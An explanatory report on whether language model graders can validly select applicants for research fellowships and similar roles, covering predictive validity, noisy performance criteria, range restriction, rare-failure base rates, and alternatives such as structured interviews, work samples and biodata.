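# Can language model graders validly select people for high-stakes research roles?

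## What it means for a grader to be valid

A language model grader is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that an organisation instructs to score applications, usually against a rubric, which is a written guide to what earns each score. Employers use these graders when they receive more applications than their staff have time to read. Some programmes that train researchers use them too, including MATS, an AI safety fellowship, which screened 2,200 applicants with one. Psychologists who study hiring use the term predictive validity for how well a score predicts people's later performance at work. They call the measure of that performance the criterion, which might be a supervisor's rating or the quality of the papers a researcher goes on to write.

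### From application to decision

Suppose a fellowship asks applicants to describe a past research project and what they would now do differently. Staff write a rubric with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. For "research judgement", an answer that only lists activities earns a 1, and one with a clear question and a suitable method earns a 3. To earn a 5, the answer must also explain which result would have changed the applicant's mind. Software combines the rubric, the applicant's answer and scoring instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a score for each criterion, often with a sentence of justification. The software adds up the scores, and the fellowship interviews everyone who gets at least 15 out of 25.

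None of this uses performance data, and a general-purpose model has no record of how the fellowship's earlier applicants went on to perform. Its scores can predict good research only if the question draws out something that matters for research, the rubric rewards it, and the model can detect it in a few hundred words of text.

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, note that scoring applicants one at a time takes little computation but leaves the scores poorly calibrated across candidates, so an applicant who scores 18 may not be better than one who scores 17. A model can instead compare applicants in pairs or rank a whole list. Ranking a list is closer to what a recruiter wants, but a long list can be too much text for a model to handle well, and the order of the applications can change the result. Zhao and Wei also want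 systems to mark each claim about a candidate as supported, contradicted or unknown. A grader that must always give a number can easily give a low score just because an application leaves something out.

The organisation then decides how to use the score. It may reject everyone below a cut-off, rank applicants and have staff work down from the top until they run out of places or time, or show the score to human reviewers as advice alongside the application. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of rejection by cut-off in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026): an application that scores below a set threshold may fail before any recruiter can look at it.

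A grader that is only meant to advise can end up rejecting candidates. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low scorers. In one of its case studies, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but starts with the greens and barely glances at the reds before rejecting them. The grader's label therefore determines the outcome for red candidates, regardless of the written procedure. An organisation that calls its grader advisory still needs to know how accurate its low scores are.

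Nobody has a good count of how many organisations use graders in this way. SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% had AI somewhere in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting. The recruiting figure covers any use, including scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, so the share who score applicants with a language model must be smaller. The panel is also not a random sample of employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers count for more.

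Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, repeat a much higher figure, that roughly 90% of employers use automated tools to filter and rank candidates, but qualify it with "allegedly". They suspect that many organisations use general-purpose models without modification, and say that business secrecy makes it hard to count how many. Counting is also difficult partly because "uses AI in hiring" covers too many different practices. Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, therefore separate finding candidates, assessing them and supporting the decision, whereas earlier research had mostly recorded only whether AI was used.

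The ICO has more specific evidence on high-volume recruitment, though it comes from conversations with just over 30 employers and the regulator calls it a snapshot. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers tended to automate the early stages, before any direct human contact, including scoring and ranking candidates from CVs and written applications. Employers told the ICO that, as a result, candidates did better in the final rounds and new staff stayed longer. These are the employers' own impressions, because the ICO did not examine outcomes. Many organisations seem not to check, since 56% in SHRM's survey said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

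### Consistency, agreement and prediction

When someone says that a grader "works", they may mean that it is consistent, that its scores match the scores people give, or that the people it scores highly go on to do better work. A consistent grader gives the same application about the same score when it grades it again or after a trivial change of formatting. Evidence of consistency or of agreement with human raters cannot show that a grader predicts who will do better work, though it is often used that way.

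Consistency is the easiest property to establish and the least informative. A grader can give an application the same score every time and still measure something useless for selecting researchers, such as the number of words in it. Inconsistency does count against a grader, because a score that changes at random cannot predict much.

Most tests of graders report agreement with human raters, because human scores are usually available and performance data are not. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), for example, compares a model's quality scores for journal articles with those of human experts. The articles were by members of the University of Sheffield's Information School, and the department's own experts had assessed them for the UK's national research evaluation. The paper notes that such reviews can feed into personnel decisions. But agreement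 shows only that the model can reproduce the experts' scores. The paper even describes the models as able to guess scores without evaluating the articles, so a high correlation may not be a sign of judgement.

Zhao and Wei urge caution because recruiters disagree with each other, often apply vague criteria, and may have made past decisions that reflect old inequities. A grader that copies recruiters copies these problems too. If the human process already picks good researchers, a grader that imitates it at low cost is worth having, but few organisations have tested their human process against later performance either.

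Researchers use the word "validity" for several things. In personnel selection, the criterion is later performance, so only evidence that a grader predicts performance can show whether it validly selects researchers. Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" differently. They built pairs of artificial résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more, asked models to choose, and measured the share of correct choices. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose correctly in 96% of pairs. The test is a useful check that a grader responds to stated qualifications, but it includes no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the candidate with more qualifications would do better work. Castleman and colleagues say that success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity.

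Such evidence is scarce. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on recruitment AI and found that studies of matching and ranking were better developed than studies of long-term outcomes. They chose the works to show the range of the field, so the imbalance may not reflect the whole literature. Their rule that a single study supports claims only about the kind of outcome it observed is still a good one.

### How strong a prediction is

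Researchers usually express predictive validity as the correlation (r) between the score at selection and a later measure of performance. It runs from −1 to 1. At 0, score and performance have no linear relationship, and at 1, all the points lie exactly on a rising line. Between 0 and 1, r shows how much better higher scorers should perform. If r = .30, applicants who score one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average should perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average.

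Few people have a feeling for what .30 means, and a comparison of two applicants helps. Pick two at random and ask how often the one with the higher score turns out to be the better performer. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions, the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, take the gap between the two applicants in score and the gap between them in performance. These gaps also have a correlation of r. The higher scorer is the better performer whenever both gaps have the same sign. After rescaling, the gaps correspond to a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of a circle, and "score gap positive" and "performance gap positive" each cover half of that circle. The correlation fixes the angle between the two halves, which is arccos(r). The signs therefore agree over a share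 1 − arccos(r)/π of all directions, which is the same quantity as the formula above.

The chance that a grader puts two random applicants in the right order is 50% at r = 0, 53% at r = .10, about 60% at r = .30, about 64% at r = .42 and about 67% at r = .50. It reaches 75% at an r of about .71. A grader with a validity of .30 would therefore get the order wrong about 40% of the time, but it could still be well worth using on a large pool, where small advantages add up over many decisions.

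For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a fellow published a paper within two years, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case had a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of .65 means that the fellow who published had the higher score in 65% of such pairs, and an AUC of .5 is no better than guessing. The AUC resembles the pairwise reading of r, but it tends to be higher because it leaves out pairs in which both people succeeded or both failed. Under the same normal assumptions, an r of .30 corresponds to an AUC of about .64 if success means an outcome above the median. What the AUC measures depends on what counted as a positive case. If it was an applicant passed by a human reviewer, even a high AUC shows only agreement with reviewers, not prediction.

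A grader can agree closely with a panel and still predict performance poorly. Suppose the grader's scores correlate .80 with the panel's scores, and the panel's scores correlate .20 with later performance. The grader's validity, meaning the correlation of its scores with later performance, could then be anywhere from about −.43 to .75. If the grader's scores predict performance only through what they share with the panel's scores, its validity is .80 × .20, or .16.

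Poor reliability makes observed validities lower than the true ones. A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated or when made by another rater, and noise in either the grader's score or the criterion weakens the correlation between them. Suppose a grader would correlate .50 with a perfect measure of research performance, but the fellowship has only supervisors' ratings with a reliability of .50. The expected correlation with those ratings would be .50 multiplied by the square root of .50, or about .35, and the drop would be due to noise in the ratings.

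The other is range restriction. An organisation learns how people perform only if it admits them, and if it admits the top scorers, everyone it can study has a similar score. If a grader has a validity of .30 across 1,000 applicants and a programme admits the 50 with the highest scores, the expected correlation between score and performance among those 50 is only about .12. In a group that small, chance alone can easily produce a correlation anywhere from −.28 to .28. The programme might well conclude that its grader is worthless even though it was quite useful for sorting the full pool. A formula can correct for range restriction under certain assumptions, but a weak result among admitted people does not by itself prove that the grader failed or that it worked.

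### Why research roles are high-stakes

These difficulties exist in all hiring, but most are worse for research roles. Many applicants compete for few places. The ICO describes a graduate scheme with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and at ratios like that a screening score decides the result for nearly everyone before a person gets involved. Outcomes also take longer to measure. A call-centre manager can count resolved calls within weeks, but it may take years to see whether a research direction was worthwhile. A programme may select several more cohorts, and replace the model behind its grader more than once, before it learns how the first cohort did.

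Some research roles also give access to sensitive systems or information, such as unreleased AI models or details of unfixed security flaws. A bad hire in one of these roles can do far more harm than wasting a salary, and a rubric for written answers about research is not designed to measure whether someone can be trusted with that access.

Mistaken rejections are harder for an organisation to notice than mistaken admissions, because its records don't show which rejected applicants would have done excellent work. If 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and a grader with a validity of .30 passes the top 200 to human reviewers, the normal model predicts that about 20 of the 50 applicants who would have performed best will get through. That is twice the 10 expected from a lottery, but the grader still rejects the other 30. With a validity of .42, about half of the 50 would reach a human reviewer.

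## Deciding what counts as success in a research role

A fellowship's staff cannot test whether their grader predicts good research until they have decided what counts as good research. They should decide this before writing the application questions, because identifying people who finish projects with little supervision requires different evidence from identifying people with original ideas.

Staff should also choose the criterion before anyone compares outcomes with scores. Suppose they record ten unrelated outcomes for each fellow, and the grader predicts none of them. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is still a 40% chance that at least one outcome will appear linked to the scores, and staff who choose their criterion afterwards can easily choose that one.

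### Five possible measures

| Measure | Delay | Main sources of noise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's or supervisor's rating | Weeks to months | Strict and lenient raters; personal liking | Work the mentor didn't see; whether the results hold up |
| Blind expert review of finished work | Months | Disagreement between experts; easy and hard projects | Who did which part; help given to colleagues; unfinished work |
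| Publications and citations | One year to many | Co-authors, field, journal reviewers | Confidential or unpublished work |
| Later jobs | One year to a decade or more | Job market, visas, personal choice | How well the person does the job |
| Staying in the field | Two years or more | Money, family, funding | Whether the person is any good at it |

Mentor ratings are the quickest to collect, and MATS uses them for its fellows, but people dislike giving low ratings. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) collected rating distributions from earlier studies of companies and found that managers rarely used the bottom two levels of a five-point scale. If nearly every fellow gets a 4, there is little variation to predict. People also give higher ratings when the ratings have consequences. In an experiment that Rilke and Sliwka reanalysed, people rated a worker about 10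 points higher out of 100 when they knew that the rating set the worker's bonus. A fellowship can reduce this problem by collecting ratings for research purposes only and promising mentors that the ratings will not affect anyone's extension or reference.

Mentors also should not see the selection scores. A mentor who knows a fellow scored highest may give that fellow better projects or read weak work generously, and the grader will then appear to have predicted the result. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. Scores can also bias other ratings during selection. *A Systematic Review of Metrics Utilized in the Selection and Prediction* (Lipman, Colbert and colleagues, 2023) cites a study at one hospital in which applicants' exam scores swayed the faculty who rated their interviews.

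Publications depend heavily on where and with whom a person works, even though they look more objective. The best evidence comes from American programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) found that students at the University of Pennsylvania published in higher-impact journals than students at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. Brass and colleagues suspect that the choice of mentor and thesis project matters more for publications than anything in the application. Among the 255 graduates who had finished their training, neither the number of papers from the PhD nor the impact of the journals predicted who would later work somewhere suited to research. A fellowship that counts papers after one year because it cannot wait ten may therefore be measuring something that has little to do with its long-term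 goals.

Later jobs take the longest to observe. The average MD-PhD student takes 8.3 years to graduate and then has clinical training to do. Jobs are also a coarse measure. Brass and colleagues counted academia, government, research institutes and the drug industry as favourable workplaces, and about 80% of the alumni in their national survey worked in one. On that measure, an academic who does almost no research counts as a success, so Brass and colleagues separately tested which alumni spent at least half their time on research.

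*E pluribus unum*, a commentary on validation research, argues against using supervisors' ratings as the only criterion. It treats ability as affecting ratings indirectly, through job knowledge and performance on work samples, and recommends measuring those as well. The fellowship in the earlier example could reasonably have two outside researchers rate each final project without knowing the fellow's name or application score. Mentors would give ratings halfway through and at the end, and staff would check two years later who is still doing research. The fellowship would write down in advance that the blind review is the main test. The mentors' ratings are still worth having because reviewers in a small field will sometimes guess whose project it is, and a project can fail for reasons outside the fellow's control.

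### How much a noisy criterion hides

For decades, the standard figure for the reliability of one supervisor's rating was .52, meaning that two supervisors' ratings of the same group of employees correlate at about .52. The figure comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Viswesvaran and colleagues (1996), *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, and it matched an earlier estimate by H. R. Rothstein. The meta-analysis also found that supervisors agreed with each other more than co-workers did, and that raters agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with other raters. So a mentor who gives the same fellow the same rating twice hasn't shown that another mentor would give it.

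A newer meta-analysis of 132 samples, Zhou and colleagues' *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), puts average reliability higher, at .65. Part of the difference comes from its method, which stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. Reliability also varied with the type of job, so Zhou and colleagues advise against using a single figure for all jobs. Some psychologists make the more basic objection that it is misleading to treat all disagreement between two supervisors as error, because each may have seen a different part of someone's work.

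The size of the figure determines how much of a grader's validity a study will miss. To work out the amount, think of each rating as the person's true performance plus random error. The error has nothing to do with the grader's score, so it adds nothing to the covariance between score and rating. But it does make the ratings more spread out. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true performance, so the standard deviation of the ratings is larger than that of true performance by a factor of 1/√reliability. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

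observed r = true r × √reliability

A grader with a true validity of .40 would therefore show an observed correlation of about .29 if one rater's reliability is .52, and .32 if it is .65. With the older figure of .52, even a perfect grader could not get above about .72. Averaging several independent raters raises reliability because their errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability), where "reliability" on the right is a single rater's.

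| Raters per fellow | Observed r if one rater's reliability is .52 | Observed r if it is .65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .29 | .32 |
| 2 | .33 | .36 |
| 3 | .35 | .37 |

Most of the gain comes from the second rater.

Researchers often invert the formula, dividing the observed correlation by √reliability to estimate the true one. An observed .20 becomes .28 with the older figure and .25 with the newer one, so the dispute changes the estimate but not the overall conclusion. The correction increases the uncertainty by the same factor as the correlation, and it is inaccurate if the errors aren't random. For example, if mentors saw the application scores, their errors would tend to correlate with those scores, and the observed correlation could already be too high. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the American professional body for psychologists who study work, advises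 organisations in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* to look for reliability estimates closer to their own case instead of defaulting to .52, and thinks that not correcting is better than correcting inaccurately.

### How well selection has predicted later work

People who select researchers and doctors have had little success in predicting who will do well, at least among those they admit. Brass and colleagues had survey data on 4,659 MD-PhD alumni from 80 programmes, and their grades, admission test scores, age, and the gap between college and the programme. Their statistical model, trained on 70% of the alumni and tested on the rest, could not usefully predict who finished within eight years, who chose a medical specialty friendly to research, who ended up in a favourable workplace or who spent at least half their time on research. Comparing only the top and bottom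 fifths on grades or test scores did not help.

For 593 students at Pennsylvania and Einstein, Brass and colleagues also had the admissions committee's overall score, which drew on the whole application and the interviews. Seventy of these students left without one or both degrees. The committee's scores helped to predict neither these departures nor publications. Programme directors have more faith in admissions signals. In an earlier survey, over 70% said that a gap before the programme definitely or probably predicted who would complete it.

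These results are weaker evidence against selection than they look. Everyone in the data had been admitted, and applicants who got in despite poor grades probably had other strengths, which would make grades look less predictive than they are. Brass and colleagues wonder whether the committee scores of admitted students covered too narrow a range. They also set a demanding standard, an AUC of at least .70. For an outcome split at the median, that corresponds to a correlation of about .44, so a predictor with a respectable correlation of .30 would fail. Average test scores did differ between alumni in favourable and unfavourable workplaces, but the two groups overlapped so much that an individual's score was a poor guide to their workplace.

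Medical residencies, the supervised jobs that American doctors take after medical school, show a similar pattern with a much shorter delay. *A Critical Disconnect* (Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, 2020) compared what five emergency medicine programmes knew about residents at selection with the residents' ratings on 23 skills after the first year. Exam scores, grades, awards and the programme's own ranking of applicants had almost no relationship with the ratings. Among the few exceptions, residents who scored one standard deviation higher on a licensing exam were rated 0.08 points higher for medical knowledge, on a scale that moves in steps of 0.5. The analysis estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant, so it may understate the effects of factors that overlap. It also included only about half of the original 418 residents, because the rest had missing data.

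Lipman and colleagues reviewed 231 studies of residency selection and found mixed results, mostly from low-quality research at single institutions. The results varied partly because the studies used different criteria for success. Licensing exam scores predicted later exam scores fairly often, but predicted clinical performance much less consistently. In one study of paediatric residents, a combination of honours grades, letters, school ranking and master's degrees predicted performance better, explaining 18% of the variance in first-year ratings (equivalent to a correlation of about .42).

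The review's most relevant finding for language model graders concerns personal statements, because graders usually score similar material. Lipman and colleagues found no study that linked personal statements to performance in residency, and readers from the same programme often disagreed about how good a statement was. Programme leaders valued the statements anyway. The review's conclusions list personal statements among the materials that low-quality research supports, which is hard to reconcile with finding no such study. If a grader reproduces readers' opinions of personal statements, there is no evidence that its scores would predict performance.

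Studies of PhD admissions have also found that most application measures predict success weakly, with letters of recommendation an exception. Hall, O'Connell and Cook, in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (2017), studied 280 students at the University of North Carolina. Test scores, grades and interview ratings did not separate the students who published most from those who published least, but recommenders' ratings did. Recommenders have often watched the applicant do research for months, which may explain the difference.

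Grant panels, which judge a detailed plan and a track record, predict success somewhat better. Li and Agha, in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), analysed more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Projects that panels scored one standard deviation worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed only the projects that panels had placed in the top fifth, and found that the scores hardly distinguished productive projects from unproductive ones. Expert scores may be good enough to remove weak proposals but nearly useless for choosing among strong ones.

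Later funding is a tempting measure of success for research fellowships. Ghosh-Choudhary, Carleton and colleagues (2022), in *Predoctoral MD-PhD grants as indicators of future NIH funding success*, studied whether grants won during training indicate who will win NIH grants later. Any such comparison is hard to interpret because the later panel can see the earlier award on the applicant's CV. Winning a fellowship may therefore help people win grants even if the fellowship chose its winners at random.

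All of these studies cover only people who were selected. A better test would also admit some rejected applicants. The Texas legislature accidentally created such a test in 1979, when it made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston take 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) summarises the results, which DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, the initially rejected and initially accepted students did not differ meaningfully in dropout, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

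The Texas case is strong evidence that those interviews added little, but it covers only applicants who were interviewed, so it doesn't show that the school could have admitted anyone who applied. With only 50 people in one group, the comparison could also have missed a difference of around a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment by Dana and colleagues suggests how interviews can fail. They asked students to predict other students' grades for a term. Predictions based on background information, including previous grades, correlated .61 with the actual grades, but predictions based on both that information and a 20-minute interview correlated only .31. There were only seven sets of grades to predict, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, an organisation should check that adding a new score improves its predictions, since extra information can make people's predictions worse.

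*Medical School Admission Using the Multiple Mini-Interview* (Eva, Wood and Norman, 2012) examines admissions at McMaster University in Canada, where applicants go through a series of short, separately scored interviews. Applicants whom McMaster accepted later did better on national licensing exams than those it rejected who trained elsewhere, though the schools they attended may account for some of the gap. A research fellowship could copy this design with little effort by looking up what its rejected applicants went on to publish, but it would miss those who gave up research because they were rejected.

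### When a language model rates the work

Expert reviewers are expensive, so a fellowship may want a language model to rate the finished projects too. *From Text to Insight* (*Personnel Psychology*, 2026) gives some support for this. Several models and human raters scored 744 pieces of written work. The best models' ratings correlated up to .62 with the consensus of an outside expert panel, compared with .50 for the human raters' pooled ratings. Newer models were also less prone to halo effects, in which one good or bad feature affects the ratings of everything else. Agreement with experts matters more here than at selection, because expert opinion of finished work is one of the outcomes a fellowship might choose to predict, though experts who read only the text can miss a faulty experiment.

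Rilke and Sliwka's results show how much a model's ratings depend on the information it gets. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to rate the chief executives of the 500 companies in a major US share index and to put the worst fifth in the bottom category. It put 0.2% there, and only 0.8% when it rated five executives at a time. The model avoided low marks as much as human managers do.

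GPT-5-mini did much better with numbers. In the experiment with bonuses, workers had typed out 100 hard-to-read images over ten pages, and raters had to estimate a worker's overall percentage from one page. The raters also knew that the average across all workers was 42.5%. Because a single page is a noisy sample, the best estimate lies between the page's result and the average. GPT-5-mini's estimates were almost exactly optimal, at about 36% for a worker who got 30% on the page. Its average error was about 9 points smaller than human raters' error, or about 13 points smaller when a bonus was at stake. Few research outcomes can be measured this clearly, and rating someone's research judgement is probably more like the task with the executives.

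A more serious problem arises if the same model grades both the application and the finished work. Suppose the model gives higher scores to a certain style of writing, and that style accounts for 30% of the variance in both its application scores and its ratings of final reports. If fellows keep the same style throughout, the two sets of scores will correlate .30 even if the application scores are unrelated to the quality of the research. The fellowship would then report a respectable validity that reflected only the model's consistent bias toward that style.

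Rilke and Sliwka's second study has a version of this problem. They had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five levels of quality, then had another copy of the model rate them. When it rated five at a time against a set distribution, it put roughly the right share at each level. This shows the model can recognise applications that meet its own standard, but an employer's standard may be different.

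Using a different model to rate the outcome reduces the problem but may not remove it. *From Text to Insight* found that AI systems were more consistent than human raters, and some of that consistency could come from preferences that the models share. It is safer to have experts who have seen no machine scores rate at least a random sample of the projects. If the application scores correlate .30 with the model's ratings of those projects but close to zero with the experts' ratings, the fellowship should rely on the experts' ratings.

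### Rare, serious failures

For some roles, the most important outcome is one that almost never happens, such as leaking unreleased research or inventing data. Because so few applicants would do either, even a very good grader would be wrong about most of the applicants it flagged.

Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 10, or 1%, would commit a serious breach. Suppose that a screen has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who would, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of the people who would not. It flags 8 of the 10. It also flags 99 of the other 990. Of the 107 people it flags, only 8 are real cases, so the screen is right about roughly 7.5% of them. In general, with prevalence p,

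share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If only one applicant in 1,000 would commit a breach, the share of flagged applicants who would do so falls to about 0.8%. At the original rate of 1%, the screen would need a specificity of about 99.2% for half of its flags to be correct. The risk among the 893 people it clears is about 0.2% instead of 1%, but they still include two of the ten who would commit a breach.

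The assumed 80% and 90% are also generous. If a fellowship admits 50 people a year and 1% of them commit a serious breach, it would have about one case every two years and would probably not discover all of them. Even after a decade, it could have too few cases to estimate any test's sensitivity. Measures of ability are a poor substitute for data on breaches. Lipman and colleagues cite a study at one institution in which applicants with higher exam scores were over seven times as likely to have listed their publications inaccurately.

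An organisation that rejected everyone flagged in this example would turn away 99 innocent people to stop 8. It would do better to use a flag only as a reason to check specific facts, such as whether a listed paper exists. It would also do better to protect sensitive material by limiting what new researchers can access and logging what they do with it, because those controls also cover people the screen missed.

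## Choosing what to grade: structured interviews, work samples and biodata

A grader can only score what applicants send in, so the choice of questions and tasks limits what it can predict. Three of the selection methods that do well in psychologists' studies can produce material for a grader. A structured interview asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample has applicants do part of the job or something close to it. Biodata (biographical data) are scored facts about an applicant's past.

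### Samples and signs

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished samples from signs. A sample is a piece of the behaviour the job requires, such as finding errors in an experiment. A sign is evidence of a trait that should help with the job, such as intelligence or persistence.

Signs require an extra inference because the grader must first infer a trait, then predict performance from it. Suppose enthusiasm in an essay correlates .50 with real motivation, and motivation correlates .30 with research performance. If enthusiasm has no other link to performance, the two will correlate only .15. A sample doesn't require inferring a trait, but it works only if the task resembles the job and applicants behave on it roughly as they would at work.

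Samples of job behaviour predict performance better, on average, than general tests of ability and personality. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare 25 selection methods in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* and find that the best predictors tend to be specific to a job. They also treat questions about past behaviour as samples, though less direct ones, because applicants describe what they did instead of doing it.

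Hough and Oswald argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that the match between what a method measures and what it has to predict matters more than the type of method. In a 2005 study they cite, medical students took a situational judgement test, which described situations involving other people and asked how to respond. The test predicted performance at medical schools that concentrated on patient care, but not at schools that concentrated on basic science. Similarly, a fellowship that asks applicants about teamwork may predict mentors' ratings of their collaboration but learn little about the quality of their experiments.

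A CV consists mostly of signs. Degrees and well-known employers suggest ability, and years of experience suggest skill, although experience is a very weak predictor. The papers on a CV are samples of past research, but only if someone reads them, and a co-author may have done the best parts. Applicants also choose what to include, so a grader comparing two CVs is partly comparing how well people present themselves.

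A motivation essay is a sign of motivation and a sample of persuasive writing. Researchers need to write persuasively in grant proposals, for instance, but such writing is a small part of most research jobs. In medicine, Lipman and colleagues found no study that linked personal statements to performance in residency. A fellowship could still ask for a short, unscored statement to check that applicants understand what the programme does.

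### Structured interviews

Building a structured interview starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the role do. Staff can ask mentors to recall times when a fellow did notably well or badly, which psychologists call the critical incident method. They turn these incidents into questions about the applicant's past or about hypothetical situations, and describe what poor, adequate and excellent answers to each question would contain. Interviewers then ask every applicant the same questions, score each answer against its descriptions and add up the scores.

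Suppose several mentors remember fellows who discovered, shortly before a deadline, that a promising result came from a bug. The fellowship could ask applicants to describe a failed project, or a result they believed that turned out to be wrong, and explain how they found out and what they did next. An answer that only blames bad luck or a colleague would earn a 1. One that identifies the cause and describes a sensible fix would earn a 3. A 5 would also require the applicant to explain which check exposed the problem, who needed to know and what they changed in their later work.

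Such an interview should predict performance mainly because people who have handled a problem well before are more likely to do so again, and because the fixed questions make the answers comparable. In an unstructured interview, one applicant may spend 20 minutes on a failed experiment and another on a shared hobby. Structured interviews also tend to focus on qualities more closely related to job performance. Huffcutt and colleagues attributed part of the advantage of structured interviews to this focus in a 2001 meta-analysis, which Hough and Oswald cite.

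*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined 245 correlations from studies of 86,311 people and found that an interview's validity depended on its content, how interviewers conducted it and the outcome it had to predict. A fixed list of questions is therefore not enough. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) points out that there is no standard structured interview to buy, so a manager who hears that the method works still has to pay to develop a good one.

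Some of an interview's apparent validity may also come from likeability rather than ability. Hough and Oswald note that likeable people can get higher scores both from interviewers and from the supervisors who later rate them. A grader that reads written answers can't respond to a friendly manner, so its scores may correlate less with supervisors' ratings even if it identifies good researchers just as well.

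A grader reading written answers can't ask what the applicant personally did, as an interviewer can, and has to rely on what the applicant chose to write. The fellowship can partly make up for this by including follow-up questions in the original prompt, such as which decisions were the applicant's own and what evidence was available at the time. Applicants who write at home also have more time to polish their answers and can get help.

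### Work samples

To build a work sample, staff choose a task that matters in the job and that applicants can finish in a reasonable time. Every applicant gets the same materials, instructions and time limit. Staff write the scoring guide before they see any answers, since otherwise they may adjust it to favour answers they like.

Checklists work well for scoring some tasks. In research for the US Army in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer recorded whether they did each necessary step correctly. The Army used these tests to measure job performance, but a selection test can be scored the same way.

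The fellowship could give applicants for a research role a two-page report of a flawed experiment and 45 minutes to criticise it. The report might claim that a new training method makes a language model more accurate, although some test questions also appeared in the training data, the researchers ran each condition only once, and the new method used twice as much computing power as the old one. For each flaw, applicants would get one point for finding it, one for explaining how it could have produced the result and one for proposing a workable check, for a maximum of nine. To discourage long lists of guesses, the fellowship could ask for only the three most serious problems.

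Grading is easier here than for a general question about research judgement, because the grader only has to check whether an answer identifies the overlap between training and test questions. Staff can verify the result by reading the answer. The score still depends on the quality of the checklist. A strong applicant may find a real flaw that is missing from the checklist, so the grader should pass unlisted flaws to a person instead of giving them no credit.

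In another task, applicants could extend a small codebase, for example by adding a new measure to a program that analyses experiments. Software can test whether the code gives correct results, including on cases the applicant hasn't seen, so the grader only has to judge whether the code is clear and the design sensible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a take-home test for some engineering applicants.

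Work samples should predict performance because applicants have to use the same skills as in the job. But Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples don't suit jobs in which people learn the necessary skills after they are hired. For example, a fellowship that teaches programming would favour people who already had the training if it tested programming at entry. Asking applicants to critique an experiment in plain language, without specialised software, would suit such a programme better.

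A short test also shows what people can do when they are trying hard. Psychologists distinguish this maximum performance from typical performance, which is what someone does over a long period. Research takes months, and a person who criticises experiments well for 45 minutes may still fail to finish one. A question about a past project can give some evidence of persistence, so it makes sense to use both the test and the question.

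### Biodata

Unlike a CV, a biodata questionnaire asks every applicant about the same parts of their past, usually with a fixed set of answers. A version for researchers might ask how often the applicant has tried to reproduce someone else's result in the last two years, whether other people have used software the applicant wrote, and what happened to the applicant's longest independent project. The reasoning is much the same as for interview questions about past behaviour, but the questionnaire covers more topics in less time.

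The difficult part is writing the key, which sets how many points each answer earns. In rational keying, experts decide this from their knowledge of the job. In empirical keying, developers use data on how people who gave each answer later performed. Suppose 600 former fellows had answered the question about reproducing results, and those who had reproduced results at least twice later produced better projects. An empirical key would give that answer more points. If fellows who had done it ten times produced no better projects than those who had done it twice, they would earn no extra points, even if ten attempts impressed the staff more.

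Developers must then test an empirical key on people whose data they did not use to build it, because the key will partly reflect chance patterns in the original data. For example, a fellowship might have performance records for 50 former fellows and their answers to 40 questions, none of which has any real connection with performance. If it kept the five questions with the strongest correlations in either direction and awarded points according to those directions, the total score would typically correlate about .5 with performance among those 50 people, but the expected correlation among new applicants would be zero.

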